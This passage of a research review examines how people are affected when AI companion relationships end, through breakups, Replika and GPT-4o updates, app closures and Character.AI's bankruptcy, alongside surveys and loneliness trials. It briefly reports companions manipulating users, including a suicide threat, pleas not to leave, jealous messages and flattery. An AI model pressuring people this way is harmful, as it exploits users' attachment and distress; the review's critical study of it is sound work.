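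Testing how companions respond to a breakup would require a different audit, in which the simulated user has months of shared history with the companion and sends a message such as "I'm deleting this app and I won't be back". If the role-play explanation is right, companions should respond much more strongly to that than to "I'm heading out", because a breakup is a more dramatic scene. The suicide threat that Chen and Hiniker reported and Quinn's pleas to Martin both fit this prediction, but two cases can't confirm it.

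Whichever cause matters most, a plea is not evidence that the model is suffering. The Harvard experiment shows this clearly. Some participants read that Jessie existed solely for them and needed them to stay, while others were wished a peaceful day. The messages differed only because the software had put participants in different groups, and the researchers had chosen both messages beforehand. In a commercial app the model composes the plea itself, but it would do the same for a character in a short story. Philosophers disagree about whether any AI system could have feelings, but a model without them could still write "Please don't leave".

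## When the company ends the relationship: updates, retirements and closures

The people in the Harvard goodbye experiments had known Jessie for 15 minutes at most. No ethics committee would let researchers give people a partner for a year and then take it away from half of them at random. But several companies have changed or withdrawn chatbots for all their users at once, and researchers can learn from what happened next.

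An event like this is a natural experiment, in which something outside the researchers' control changes people's circumstances for reasons unrelated to how they were feeling. When users end the relationship themselves, it is hard to separate the effects of the breakup from whatever led to it. Martin left when the relationship was already frightening him, and Ayrin left when she was falling for someone else. An update reaches contented and restless users on the same day, so if the mood of a forum changes sharply that week, the update is the most likely reason.

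This is still weaker than a real experiment, because there is usually no similar group of users who kept their companions. That makes it hard to separate the effect of the update from the effects of anything else that happened that week, such as a burst of press coverage.

### Replika: the same companion, or someone else?

Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy. The following month, Reuters' *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* told the story of Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old user. He had turned to the app when he was lonely and bored during the pandemic, after temporarily closing his leathermaking business. He designed an avatar called Lily Rose, and their friendship became romantic and then erotic. After the update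 she turned down his advances, and he described her as a shell of her former self.

After the change, many Replika users thought they had a different companion, even though Lily Rose, for example, presumably still had her name, her pink hair and whatever the app had saved about the relationship. Car owners may be furious when the manufacturer switches off their heated seats, but they don't think they have a different car. Researchers call the Replika users' sense of having lost an individual "identity discontinuity".

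*Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, a 2024 working paper by Julian De Freitas, Noah Castelo and colleagues, found that the removal of erotic role-play led users to see their companion as no longer the same individual. Users who felt this more strongly tended to mourn more and to value the "new" companion less relative to the original. The paper also found that users of AI companions felt closer to them than to their best human friend.

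Something similar happens when people change. In a 2015 study, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked relatives of patients with neurodegenerative diseases whether the patient still seemed like the same person. Changes in moral character made patients seem like strangers far more than memory loss did. A companion that remembers everything but has gone cold fits this pattern. This pattern may also explain why users felt they had lost a partner after an update that the company could regard as removing one feature.

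De Freitas and colleagues published a larger study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2026. They analysed 54,861 posts from subreddits about Replika and ChatGPT, written in the 30 days before and after a major update to each product, according to the Harvard Gazette report *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026). The study goes beyond the working paper, which appeared the year before the ChatGPT update. But both papers cover the same Replika update and report that some users felt closer to their companions than to most people. The new study is probably an expansion of the same project, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence about Replika.

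The team classified each post as positive, neutral or negative, identified its main emotion, and noted whether it expressed loss or mentioned mental health. On the Replika subreddit, negative posts rose from 13% to 38%. Some of that anger presumably came from customers who had paid for a feature and lost it, so the posts about loss are more informative about attachment. Those posts also increased, and users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About a fifth of the posts expressing attachment-related loss also mentioned mental health, using terms such as "depressed", "suicide" or "can't cope".

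The whole jump from 13% to 38% could come from new people posting, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of Replika's users became unhappy. In a hypothetical case, 100 people each post once in a normal month, and 13 of the posts are negative. After the update, the same 100 people post in the same mood as before, and 40 others who normally only read the forum each post a complaint. Now 53 of the 140 posts are negative, which is 38%. Those 40 people would really be upset, so the update would still have done harm, but we couldn't tell from the percentage how many of the silent users felt the same.

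The mental health figure also needs cautious interpretation because, as De Freitas points out, the study detected words rather than clinical diagnoses. A post urging other users to call a suicide helpline also contains the word "suicide", and the subreddit's moderators shared such resources after the update.

### Soulmate: a closure with time to say goodbye

Replika users still had their companions, but the companions rejected them. The rejection, rather than the loss, may have caused most of their distress. The closure of the Soulmate app at the end of September 2023 helps separate the two, because its companions didn't start rejecting users first. Users learned of the closure a few days in advance.

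Jaime Banks, who studies human relationships with technology at Syracuse University, saw users discussing the coming shutdown online. She obtained ethics approval in about a day and collected accounts from 58 of them for *Deletion, Departure, Death* (2024). The title reflects how differently they understood the shutdown, which for some was closer to losing a piece of software and for others closer to a bereavement. One man, Mike, felt he was losing the love of his life. The users regarded their feelings about the connection as real, though they knew their companions weren't real people.

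People can grieve for a companion that never rejected them. Banks reached users during the loss, which avoids some of the problems of asking people to recall a breakup years later. But she had no measure of how they felt a month earlier, and people who weren't bothered by the closure had less reason to respond.

Some Soulmate users re-created their companions on other apps, where they could copy the name and behaviour. This raises the question of whether the result is the same companion. Replika's users faced the same question when their companions' behaviour changed but the app and name did not.

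### GPT-4o: withdrawn, restored and retired

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu of models. The company had advertised the new model, but many users did not realise they would lose the old one. GPT-5 was reportedly colder and less inclined to flatter people and agree with them. Ayrin had lost interest in Leo partly because he agreed with everything she said, but many other people badly missed GPT-4o's warmth.

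Boles reports that the share of negative posts on the ChatGPT subreddits rose from 20% to 33%, and that about 15% of the posts expressing attachment-related loss mentioned mental health. The changes were smaller than on the Replika subreddit, which makes sense because most people on a ChatGPT forum aren't in love with it. Including their posts makes the forum-wide changes smaller, however intensely others grieve, so the figures don't show that someone with a partner on ChatGPT suffers less than someone with a partner on Replika.

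Bursts of bad feeling began with updates to two different products, two and a half years apart, so the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Huiqian Lai, also at Syracuse, used 1,482 social media posts to study the campaign to bring GPT-4o back. She found that people protested mainly because they had built their work around the model or were attached to it as a companion. She also found that taking away the choice of model helped turn private complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. People could object to losing that choice without grieving for the model, and it would be hard to separate the two reactions just by counting angry posts.

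#### The view from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI

The subreddit that Ayrin founded gives a closer look at the people who did have partners on ChatGPT. *My Boyfriend is AI* covers the subreddit's 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025, when the community had more than 27,000 members. Software grouped the posts into six themes by similarity of meaning. A language model then suggested a title and summary for each theme, which the researchers checked.

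Coping with model updates and loss was the fourth-largest theme, with 16.73% of posts. The largest, couple photos and other shared images, had 19.85%. Posters named ChatGPT or another OpenAI system as the platform for a relationship in 36.7% of posts, and Replika in 1.6%, so a change at OpenAI could affect much of the forum at once.

The largest group of posts about updates described rupture and bereavement. It contained 68 posts, or 4.5% of the whole sample, if the paper's figure of 26.98% is a share of the roughly 252 posts about updates. The paper calls it a share "of all discussions", but the percentages in this part of the paper fit the smaller base. Another 56 posts described a companion's personality drifting even when the model had supposedly stayed the same.

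One user wrote in a post that the week without GPT-4o felt "like my heart was ripped from my chest", and that the day it returned was one of the best of their life. Another had been happily "married" to an AI husband for ten months and couldn't stop crying when he rejected them for the first time. A third had applied for 13-hour shifts to pay for access to their companion. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o within days, but only for paying subscribers.

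One user complained that ChatGPT had become much stricter since GPT-4o came back and would hardly go further than a kiss. OpenAI may have tightened its rules. But a chatbot's replies vary from day to day anyway, and people who had just lost a companion may also have been watching for differences they would previously have ignored.

Another user reported that GPT-5 had told them it was not the same being as their companion and wouldn't pretend to be. The reply clearly hurt, but it isn't good evidence about whether the companion had survived, because the model produced a plausible answer to a question about itself. A user who asked more hopefully might have got a more hopeful answer.

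The sample probably overstates how much of the forum's discussion is usually about updates. It ends in the month GPT-5 came out, when the community was in upheaval. It also includes only the top-ranked posts, and members may be especially likely to vote for someone who is heartbroken. Still, 25.4% of posts reported a clear net benefit from an AI relationship, and 3.0% described net harm. A language model made those judgements too, and it agreed only moderately with a second model that the researchers used as a check.

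#### Trying to bring a companion back

Many users tried to undo the change. About 56 posts in the theme shared ways of preserving a companion. One user recommended keeping logs of important conversations, writing custom instructions, retelling the story of the relationship to the new model, and repeating a small ritual every day. Other members suggested asking a companion to describe its own style in detail while it still sounded right, then saving the description. Participants in *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* also used instructions to preserve companions that an update could derail.

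These methods can help, but they can't restore the old model, so the companion may use the right pet names and still sound wrong to the user.

*"Death" of a Chatbot*, partly by the same MIT researchers, describes the end of a companion as something users have to make sense of. The result depends on whom or what they hold responsible, how final the ending seems and how human they take the companion to be. Finality seems especially important after an update. When an app closes, users at least know it's gone, but after an update they may think one more paragraph of instructions might bring their partner back. They then have a reason to keep trying every evening, and are disappointed each time it fails. GPT-4o's return in August also gave people a good reason to hope the next time.

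When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could easily be hundreds of thousands of people. Only subscribers could choose GPT-4o, so its share among them was higher.

The two withdrawals of GPT-4o are a poor test of whether notice helps, even though users had little warning in August and two weeks' notice in February. The people still using the model in February had kept paying for it for six months while newer models were available, so they were probably more attached than the average user in August. If they grieved more, that wouldn't mean the notice had made things worse.

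### Character.AI: a closure that may not happen

On 12 October 2026 Character.AI announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its sale or reorganisation. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that families had filed several lawsuits against the company, saying their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform.

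Users could still talk to their characters, but the company warned that it would wind the platform down if it couldn't find a suitable buyer. It reminded them that they could export their data and linked to support resources. The Guardian feature, in InoSMI's translation, describes the despair on Reddit in one sentence, without numbers, and those users feared a loss that hadn't happened yet.

Most of them now seem likely to keep their characters. The main bidder for the app was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company created in Delaware on 13 November. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backers secret until a judge required it to name them. Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was supporting the bidder. On 2 December Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful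 Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of more than $32 million. Users' accounts, characters and chat histories will move with the platform. The court still has to approve the sale at a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month.

Accounts belonging to under-18s will not transfer. Attorneys general from 42 states had opposed the sale over children's privacy, and put the number of minors' accounts at 2.1 million, out of more than 21 million in the United States. Character.AI had already banned minors from open-ended conversations with its characters, so for many of these teenagers the main loss had come with that ban.

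For adults, a new owner solves only part of the problem. Smirks and Pangs is also buying the AI models, and if it later replaces them with something cheaper or safer, users could lose the companion they knew even if everything else stays the same, as Replika's users did in 2023. The sale also affects people who have already left. Someone who stopped writing to a Character.AI boyfriend in 2025 but never deleted the account may find that a company they have never heard of now has their full chat history.

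### China: a date on the calendar

Far more relationships may have ended in China in July 2026, though the number is uncertain. In *The Grief Nobody Counted*, the blogger Tim Green (writing as rawveg, 2026) retells the story of Bagel Su, a 21-year-old student whom the news site Rest of World interviewed. For more than a year she had a boyfriend on Doubao, the chatbot from TikTok's parent company ByteDance. She knew she would lose him on 15 July, when new national rules on human-like AI services took effect, and she cried every day for the week before. He had told her he wanted her to move on, but also that he would find a way to come back.

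Green calls the removals the largest deliberate withdrawal of emotional support ever carried out, but also complains that nobody is measuring their effect on people. Without a count from ByteDance, the regulator or anyone else, the claim about size is a guess. Green also wrote the post with the help of AI. Su's story is evidence that at least one person lost a companion on a known date, but not that millions did.

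The cause is also not entirely clear. The new Chinese rules prohibit virtual partners for minors but, by Green's account, are not a general ban. If Doubao removed romantic personas for adults as well, the company may have decided that this was easier or safer than meeting the new requirements. The authorities published the rules on 10 April, more than three months before they took effect, but Green says users had ten days' notice. If that is right, companies had far longer to prepare than users did.

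Su's boyfriend promised to return, a comforting thing that a character like him would probably say. The promise might have made the last week easier to bear, but it also left her with something to wait for, which could make the loss harder to accept than a plain goodbye.

### Grief without pleading

Martin's story couldn't show whether he would have been just as devastated without Quinn's pleas, but these cases help answer that. When a company closes an app, the users don't want to leave, so the chatbot doesn't have to talk them out of it, yet people still grieve. Manipulation at the moment of parting therefore can't be the only cause of the distress, and a chatbot that accepted every breakup politely would still leave some people heartbroken.

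Pleading can still do harm. The suicide threat on Character.AI frightened a woman, which is a different kind of harm from missing someone. An imposed ending spares the user the pleading, but it can hurt in other ways. The user still wants the relationship, has had little or no time to get used to losing it, and may be angry with a company that won't answer. One type of ending could therefore hurt as much as the other, but for different reasons.

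Ayrin cried whenever the memory limit cut off a version of Leo, which was a small imposed ending, but she left quietly when she chose to go. People who choose to leave have often lost interest first, which is one of the main reasons to expect imposed endings to be worse on average.

Design choices made long before the end can also affect how much it hurts. Suppose an app spends a year sending jealous notifications and asking its user for reassurance, then goes bankrupt. Even if the chatbot doesn't plead on the last day, its earlier behaviour may have made the user more attached and left them with fewer other people to turn to. The company could still be partly responsible for how much the end hurt.

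De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient, but that it also makes users vulnerable to whatever the company does. This seems right, even when the company has good intentions. Protecting minors and making a model less sycophantic are reasonable aims, but pursuing each left some adults in mourning.

### Following people instead of posts

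All the before-and-after numbers come from Reddit, so, like other forum research, they probably overrepresent people who are struggling. De Freitas expects people who post there to be heavier users than most and to react more strongly.

The 30-day window is also too short to show whether the people who were upset on a forum after an update had recovered months later. Human breakups often feel unbearable for a while and then gradually stop hurting. If AI breakups usually follow the same course, a study that stops after a month will make them look worse than they are. It will also miss the most serious cases if some people are still trying to rebuild a lost companion a year later.

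Researchers could fix part of this with data they already have. Reddit users generally keep the same username, so a study could look only at people who posted both before and after an update and see how each one changed. It could also compare them with users of a companion app that didn't change that month, which would help separate the effect of the update from the effects of other news.

A better study would recruit people before the loss. This is difficult when a company gives no warning, but GPT-4o's users had two weeks and Soulmate's had a few days, which was enough time for Banks to recruit participants. Character.AI's characters will change hands around the end of December. A researcher could survey a few hundred of their users now, including some who barely care, and survey the same people again in the spring. If the new owner doesn't change the characters, the results would show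 how people's feelings about a companion change over a few ordinary months, which would provide a baseline for judging the next closure.

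## Surveys and trials: who has AI partners, and what the relationships do to them

Researchers have surveyed thousands of young adults to find out how common AI partners are. They have also run randomised trials, in which some people talk to a chatbot every day and others don't, to see whether it does them any good. Hardly any of this research is about breakups, but it gives some idea of how many people could go through one and what they might lose, which counting unhappy posts after an update can't show.

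### How many people have an AI partner

In *Secret Soulmates*, Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. They asked whether respondents had ever chatted with an AI companion "that acts like a committed romantic partner", on a scale from "never" to "often". Their report also cites a Gallup survey of 2,500 young adults and an earlier survey of their own. OpenAI published an estimate for ChatGPT in October 2025. The results differ widely, mostly because each source counted something different.

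| Source | Group | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willoughby and colleagues | US adults aged 18–30 with a human partner | "Often" chatting with an AI that acts like a committed partner | 15% |
| Willoughby and colleagues | The same people | Having at least experimented with this in the past | a further 34% |
| Willoughby and colleagues' earlier survey | US adults | Using an AI romantic companion | about 20% |
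| Gallup | Young adults aged 18–28 | Using a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the last month | 10% |
| OpenAI | People using ChatGPT in a given week | Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it | 0.15% |

Even the people who answered "often" were not necessarily in a relationship. Willoughby and colleagues believe, based on other surveys, that these people chatted with a romantic companion at least once a month. About 11% of the sample often talked to several companions, and 8% often masturbated while talking to one. Someone who uses a chatbot mainly as interactive pornography could answer "often" without regarding any character as a partner, and would probably not grieve over losing one.

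The sample is another reason for caution, because it came from commercial online panels. Their members sign up to answer surveys for rewards, and some click through at random. In one such survey in 2022, the Pew Research Center found that 12% of respondents under 30 claimed a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Careless answers distort results most when the true figure is low. If one person in five picked an answer at random on a four-point scale, they would put 5% of the sample in the "often" group. Willoughby and colleagues used attention checks and removed suspicious responses, which should have caught many of these people. But 15.1% of their final sample described themselves as completely or mostly homosexual, well above what national surveys of young adults usually find, so the sample may be unusual in other ways too.

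OpenAI's figure is so much lower partly because the company was looking for people whose attachment to ChatGPT seemed to come at the expense of their other relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which is more serious than flirting. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was still about 1.2 million people.

Companies also publish figures for messages and conversations. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, a category that includes requests for advice about a human partner. Anthropic reported in 2025 that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations with Claude. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which used a broader definition,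 found that people treated ChatGPT as a companion in 14.2% of conversation turns, and that this became more common over time.

The share of messages devoted to a use is a poor guide to the share of people who use ChatGPT that way. If someone uses it for work all day and spends ten minutes saying goodnight to a partner there, almost all of their messages in data like these will be about work.

AI romance is no longer rare among young Americans, but nobody knows how many people would call a chatbot their partner, because none of the surveys both included that question and used a representative sample.

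### How many breakups go badly

No survey seems to have measured how many AI breakups cause serious distress. Willoughby and colleagues found that about twice as many people had tried an AI romance as chatted often with an AI partner, and they suggest that some of those who tried it decided against it. Most of those people presumably stopped without much trouble. But trying an app for an evening isn't a relationship, so their experience isn't much evidence about people like Martin.

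A useful survey would ask people whether they had ever regarded a chatbot as a romantic partner, whether the relationship had ended, who or what ended it, and whether they had lost sleep, missed work or needed help afterwards. It would also have to be very large. If 3% of adults have had an AI partner and a third of those relationships have ended, a survey the size of *Secret Soulmates* would include about 24 breakups. If six of those 24 people reported serious distress, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 12% to 45%.

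The survey suggests that many people would have to get over an AI breakup without telling their human partner. Among regular users, 30% said their partner knew nothing about the AI companion, and another 25% said their partner was only somewhat or mostly aware of it. Of those who were hiding their use, 69% said it was somewhat or extremely important that their partner didn't learn the full extent of it.

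### Unhappy users and the question of which came first

In *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), the Stanford researchers Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 adults in the United States who used Character.AI. They measured well-being with six questions about things like life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging. Hundreds of the participants also donated their chats, more than 400,000 messages in total. The paper appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August and quickly became one of the main pieces of evidence that companions might be bad for people. SmarterArticles' blog post *Social Junk Food* (2026) gives many of the study's details.

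People who used the chatbots for companionship tended to have lower well-being (coefficient −0.48). Light use for productivity, entertainment or curiosity was not associated with lower well-being. According to Stanford University (2026), heavy use was associated with poor well-being among people with small offline social networks, most strongly when companionship was their main reason for using chatbots. But some intense users who were proud of their use or found it meaningful had good well-being scores.

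More surprisingly, the link between companionship and low well-being was stronger among people who confided more. The interaction coefficient was −0.38, which means that the line relating companionship to well-being slopes down more steeply as self-disclosure increases. It does not measure the effect of confiding by itself.

Between people, confiding usually brings closeness and support. Confiding in a chatbot doesn't seem to, and Zhang and Zhao suspect that one reason is that a chatbot can't confide anything in return. That's plausible, but a simpler possibility is that people with more troubles have more to confide, just as sicker people see doctors more often.

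The same problem affects the main result. Using a companion might make people unhappy, or unhappy people might turn to companions. The study supports the second explanation to some extent, because people with smaller social networks were more likely to use the chatbots for companionship. Something else could also cause both, such as a recent divorce, which may leave someone miserable and with a lot of free time. Researchers can adjust their results only for factors they measured. A one-off survey will also include some people whose companion has just changed or who are struggling to quit, and count their distress as part of having a companion.

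The study also shows how much the wording of a question matters. When asked for their main use, 12% of the participants chose companionship. Yet slightly more than half described their chatbot with words like "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner", and more than 80% of the donated sessions centred on emotional or social support. SmarterArticles goes too far in concluding that surveys may undercount companionship by a factor of more than six, because 12% is a share of people and 80% is a share of sessions from those who agreed to donate them. The survey also allowed only one main use, so someone who came for both stories and company had to leave one out. Still, the gap between 12% and half is striking because the same people answered both questions.

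*Secret Soulmates* has the same difficulty with cause and effect. It found that regular users of AI companions had less stable human relationships and communicated less well with their partners. One heading in its summary reads that secret soulmates "decrease the stability of real-life relationships", but the direction is unclear, as the text below the heading acknowledges. A failing marriage could also lead someone to look for comfort from an AI companion.

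Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured emotional isolation with a single question, increased use of social chatbots predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict later connection.

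Both could be happening, each reinforcing the other. The single question might also pick up passing moods that the broader measure misses. Even a year of data can't rule out other causes, since a bereavement in March could lead to more chatting in April and more loneliness in July.

### Trials that gave people a chatbot

Random assignment largely solves this problem, because it spreads lonely and contented people roughly evenly across the groups. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) ran the most encouraging experiments, reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. They built a caring, friendly chatbot on GPT-3 and called it Jessie, a name De Freitas's team later reused in the goodbye experiments. It showed a typing indicator, paused before replying and remembered the last 40 messages.

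Knowledge at Wharton reports that people felt significantly less lonely after one 15-minute conversation with a warm and helpful version of the chatbot, and that talking to another person helped about as much. A version that was helpful but not empathetic produced a small improvement, and a useless one produced none, so the benefit depended on how the chatbot behaved. People also underestimated how much the conversation would help.

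In another study, talking to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day relieved people's loneliness throughout the week it lasted. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's summary of the research, adds that the effect was temporary without longer use. These benefits are real, but they mostly concern how people feel soon after a conversation.

A longer trial at the University of British Columbia compared messaging a chatbot with messaging a person. According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk and colleagues recruited 296 first-semester students. For two weeks, the students messaged a supportive chatbot, messaged another student they didn't know, or wrote a short journal entry each day.

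UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the chatbot improved students' moods compared with journalling, but only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of kind words doesn't explain why it failed to reduce loneliness. A fellow student could become a friend, and the students with human partners were the most likely to keep up the routine after the study.

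In the largest trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), researchers asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate dinner alone more often. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) puts the sample at 12,365 people and reports that the AI group also spent less time with friends and family, although they found the conversations pleasant.

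The trial had about 6,000 people in each group, so even a difference of a twentieth of a standard deviation would usually be statistically significant, though most people would never notice a change that small. Neither the abstract nor Osmonbekov gives the size of the effects, so "lonelier" could mean only slightly lonelier.

The control group also had no daily task, so AI may not explain the whole result. Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination. Writing about your problems in a notebook every day for a month might do the same. A third group that kept a journal, like the students in British Columbia, would have helped to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of daily reflection.

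Other trials found little change in either direction. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people spent ten minutes a day either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. After three weeks, the researchers found no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 people use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant overall effect on loneliness. According to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, the study's broader finding was that heavy use doesn't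 make people feel good.

That finding is a correlation, although people often cite it as experimental evidence. Participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum, so the comparison between heavy and light users has the same problem as Zhang's survey. Fang herself asked whether loneliness causes heavy use or heavy use causes loneliness. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made the average participant more or less lonely.

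### How people grow close to a chatbot

Any chatbot features that make people more attached probably also make a breakup harder. The trial evidence on which features matter is less clear than the personal accounts would suggest.

In a four-week study by Mühl and Szczuka, ChatGPT-4o sometimes initiated intimacy. Tech Times UK reports that the researchers did not find that this made people feel closer. One might have expected a clear effect, since many of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed described companions pushing a relationship forward. Perhaps a chatbot's advances make people feel close only if they already want a romance, and put others off. With 72 participants, the study could also easily have missed a modest effect.

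*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of personalisation. In the study, 992 people talked to a language model about their human relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model received summaries of earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a questionnaire, and the control group's received neither.

People felt closer to the model with each session, by 0.15 points on the study's scale (d = 0.19), or 0.6 points from the first day to the fifth. But closeness grew at about the same rate whether or not the model knew anything about them. People in the personalised groups noticed the personalisation, so a failure to personalise doesn't explain the null result. After five days, participants in all groups were also more willing to say it was acceptable to seek friendship from a chatbot.

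This seems to conflict with the woman in the Washington study who felt her companion cared because he remembered small details. But this study lasted only five days, and remembering a conversation for a few days is not very impressive. Memory may matter more after months, when a couple has a history to lose. The researchers had also told the model not to amplify emotions, after seeing it do so in a pilot. A romantic companion does nearly the opposite. Everyone in the study talked to a model, so some of the increase in closeness might come from answering the same questions five days in a row.

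Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied chatbot behavior closer to romance. In trials with 3,532 people, they varied how strongly a version of Llama sought a relationship with the user. They adjusted the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text, instead of giving it written instructions. This let them change the strength of the behavior in small steps and made it hard for participants to talk the chatbot out of it.

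Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less, but showed growing signs of attachment and became more inclined to seek AI companionship. Addiction researchers call this a separation of "liking" from "wanting". Moderately relationship-seeking versions had the strongest effects on both appeal and attachment. A month of use brought no clear benefit to people's psychological or social health.

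The separation between wanting and liking fits the stories of people who went back to a companion without seeming very happy about it. If wanting can outlast liking, someone may miss a companion badly even when the relationship had stopped being much fun. But these were ordinary participants, not people who had tried to quit, so the finding doesn't settle the dispute over whether people can be addicted to chatbots.

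The trials share a weakness, which is that a month with an assigned chatbot may not resemble a relationship someone wanted, even on a small scale. For four weeks, participants in *How AI Companionship Develops* talked to a chatbot the researchers had supplied. They answered the same questions about it and about their own AI companions. Their answers about the two were most alike in the first week. By the second week, the gap had widened significantly on 16 of the 22 measures, so more time with the supplied chatbot didn't make it more like their own companion.

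### Taking AI away

In the opposite kind of experiment, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and the researchers checked for messages sent from other devices. Several members of the team had also worked on the Character.AI survey.

Compared with the one-day group, people who went two weeks without AI became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect. If the two groups had started out the same, the average person in the two-week group would have ended up less lonely than about 54% of the one-day group. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also reported more in-person contact with others (0.18) and more social support (0.10). Their mood, general well-being, and time spent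 working didn't change significantly.

Most participants (84.4%) said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity. In written answers, only 7.7% explicitly mentioned turning to people instead of a chatbot, such as by asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. Another 42.3% said their social lives had changed little or not at all. People with older ChatGPT accounts benefited more, but those who used it for more hours a day did not.

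Different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group, since about 26% of the one-day group left before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The researchers adjusted for this statistically and got similar results. Participants also knew how long they had gone without AI, and may have expected to feel more connected. But if expectation alone explained the improvements, they would probably have reported a better mood too.

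The trial doesn't show that people with AI partners would be less lonely if they left them. A fifth of the participants had never used AI for social purposes. Participants also had to accept $40 a week for giving up AI, which would tend to exclude anyone who couldn't bear to be without a companion for that amount. Everyone knew they could use ChatGPT again after two weeks. For someone with a partner on ChatGPT, the same two weeks would be a forced separation, and the first few days might be very different.

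### Why some studies find benefits and others harm

Much of the disagreement could come from when researchers ask how people feel. Suppose a nightly chat makes someone feel ten points less lonely for two hours, but also leads them to see friends a little less, which makes them two points lonelier for their other 14 waking hours. Researchers would find a clear benefit if they surveyed this person straight after the chat, but harm if they waited until the next afternoon. Over the whole day, the harm is larger (2 points × 14 hours = 28, against 10 × 2 = 20), but slightly different numbers would reverse that.

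This would explain why De Freitas and colleagues found that people felt less lonely after 15 minutes, while the French participants enjoyed their conversations but ended the month lonelier. It's also roughly what Zhang meant when she called AI companionship a "social snack".

The effect also depends on what the chatbot replaces. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness, though a pilot, unlike a large trial, can't show that the chatbot caused the improvement. Some of these adults may have had nobody else to talk to on most days, so an hour with a chatbot would have taken little time away from other people. A new student with hundreds of other new students nearby misses more chances to meet people by staying in to type. The French participants ate more dinners alone, so for some of them the chatbot seems to have replaced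 company.

The effects may also depend on whether people choose to talk to a chatbot. The French researchers asked people to have personal conversations with AI whether or not they liked the idea, whereas people who download Replika have chosen to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) also suggests that choice matters, and reports that the experience can shift people's preferences even when they didn't choose it. If so, trials that assign people to a chatbot may underestimate its benefits for willing users. They may also underestimate the harm, because willing users can spend hours a day with it for years.

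People also feel very differently about different products. Replika users felt closer to their companion than to their best friend, but *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a similar study in which ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below every human relationship they were asked about, including acquaintances and strangers. We may therefore learn very little from an average effect on ChatGPT users about the few who have a partner on ChatGPT.

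These explanations fit the results, but nobody has tested them against one another in a single trial. Researchers would need to give the same chatbot to isolated and well-connected people for different amounts of time, and ask how they felt both just after a conversation and on days without one.

If they are right, an AI breakup could hurt for weeks and still leave someone better off by the following year. A person who loses a nightly source of comfort will probably feel worse that night. If the companion had been taking the place of friends, the person might then see those friends more often. But someone with no friends to go back to might just be lonelier.

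### A trial of endings

No published trial seems to have randomised how a romantic AI relationship ends. The goodbye experiments randomised a chatbot's reply at the end of a conversation with people who barely knew it, and Zhao and colleagues randomised a temporary break from an assistant.

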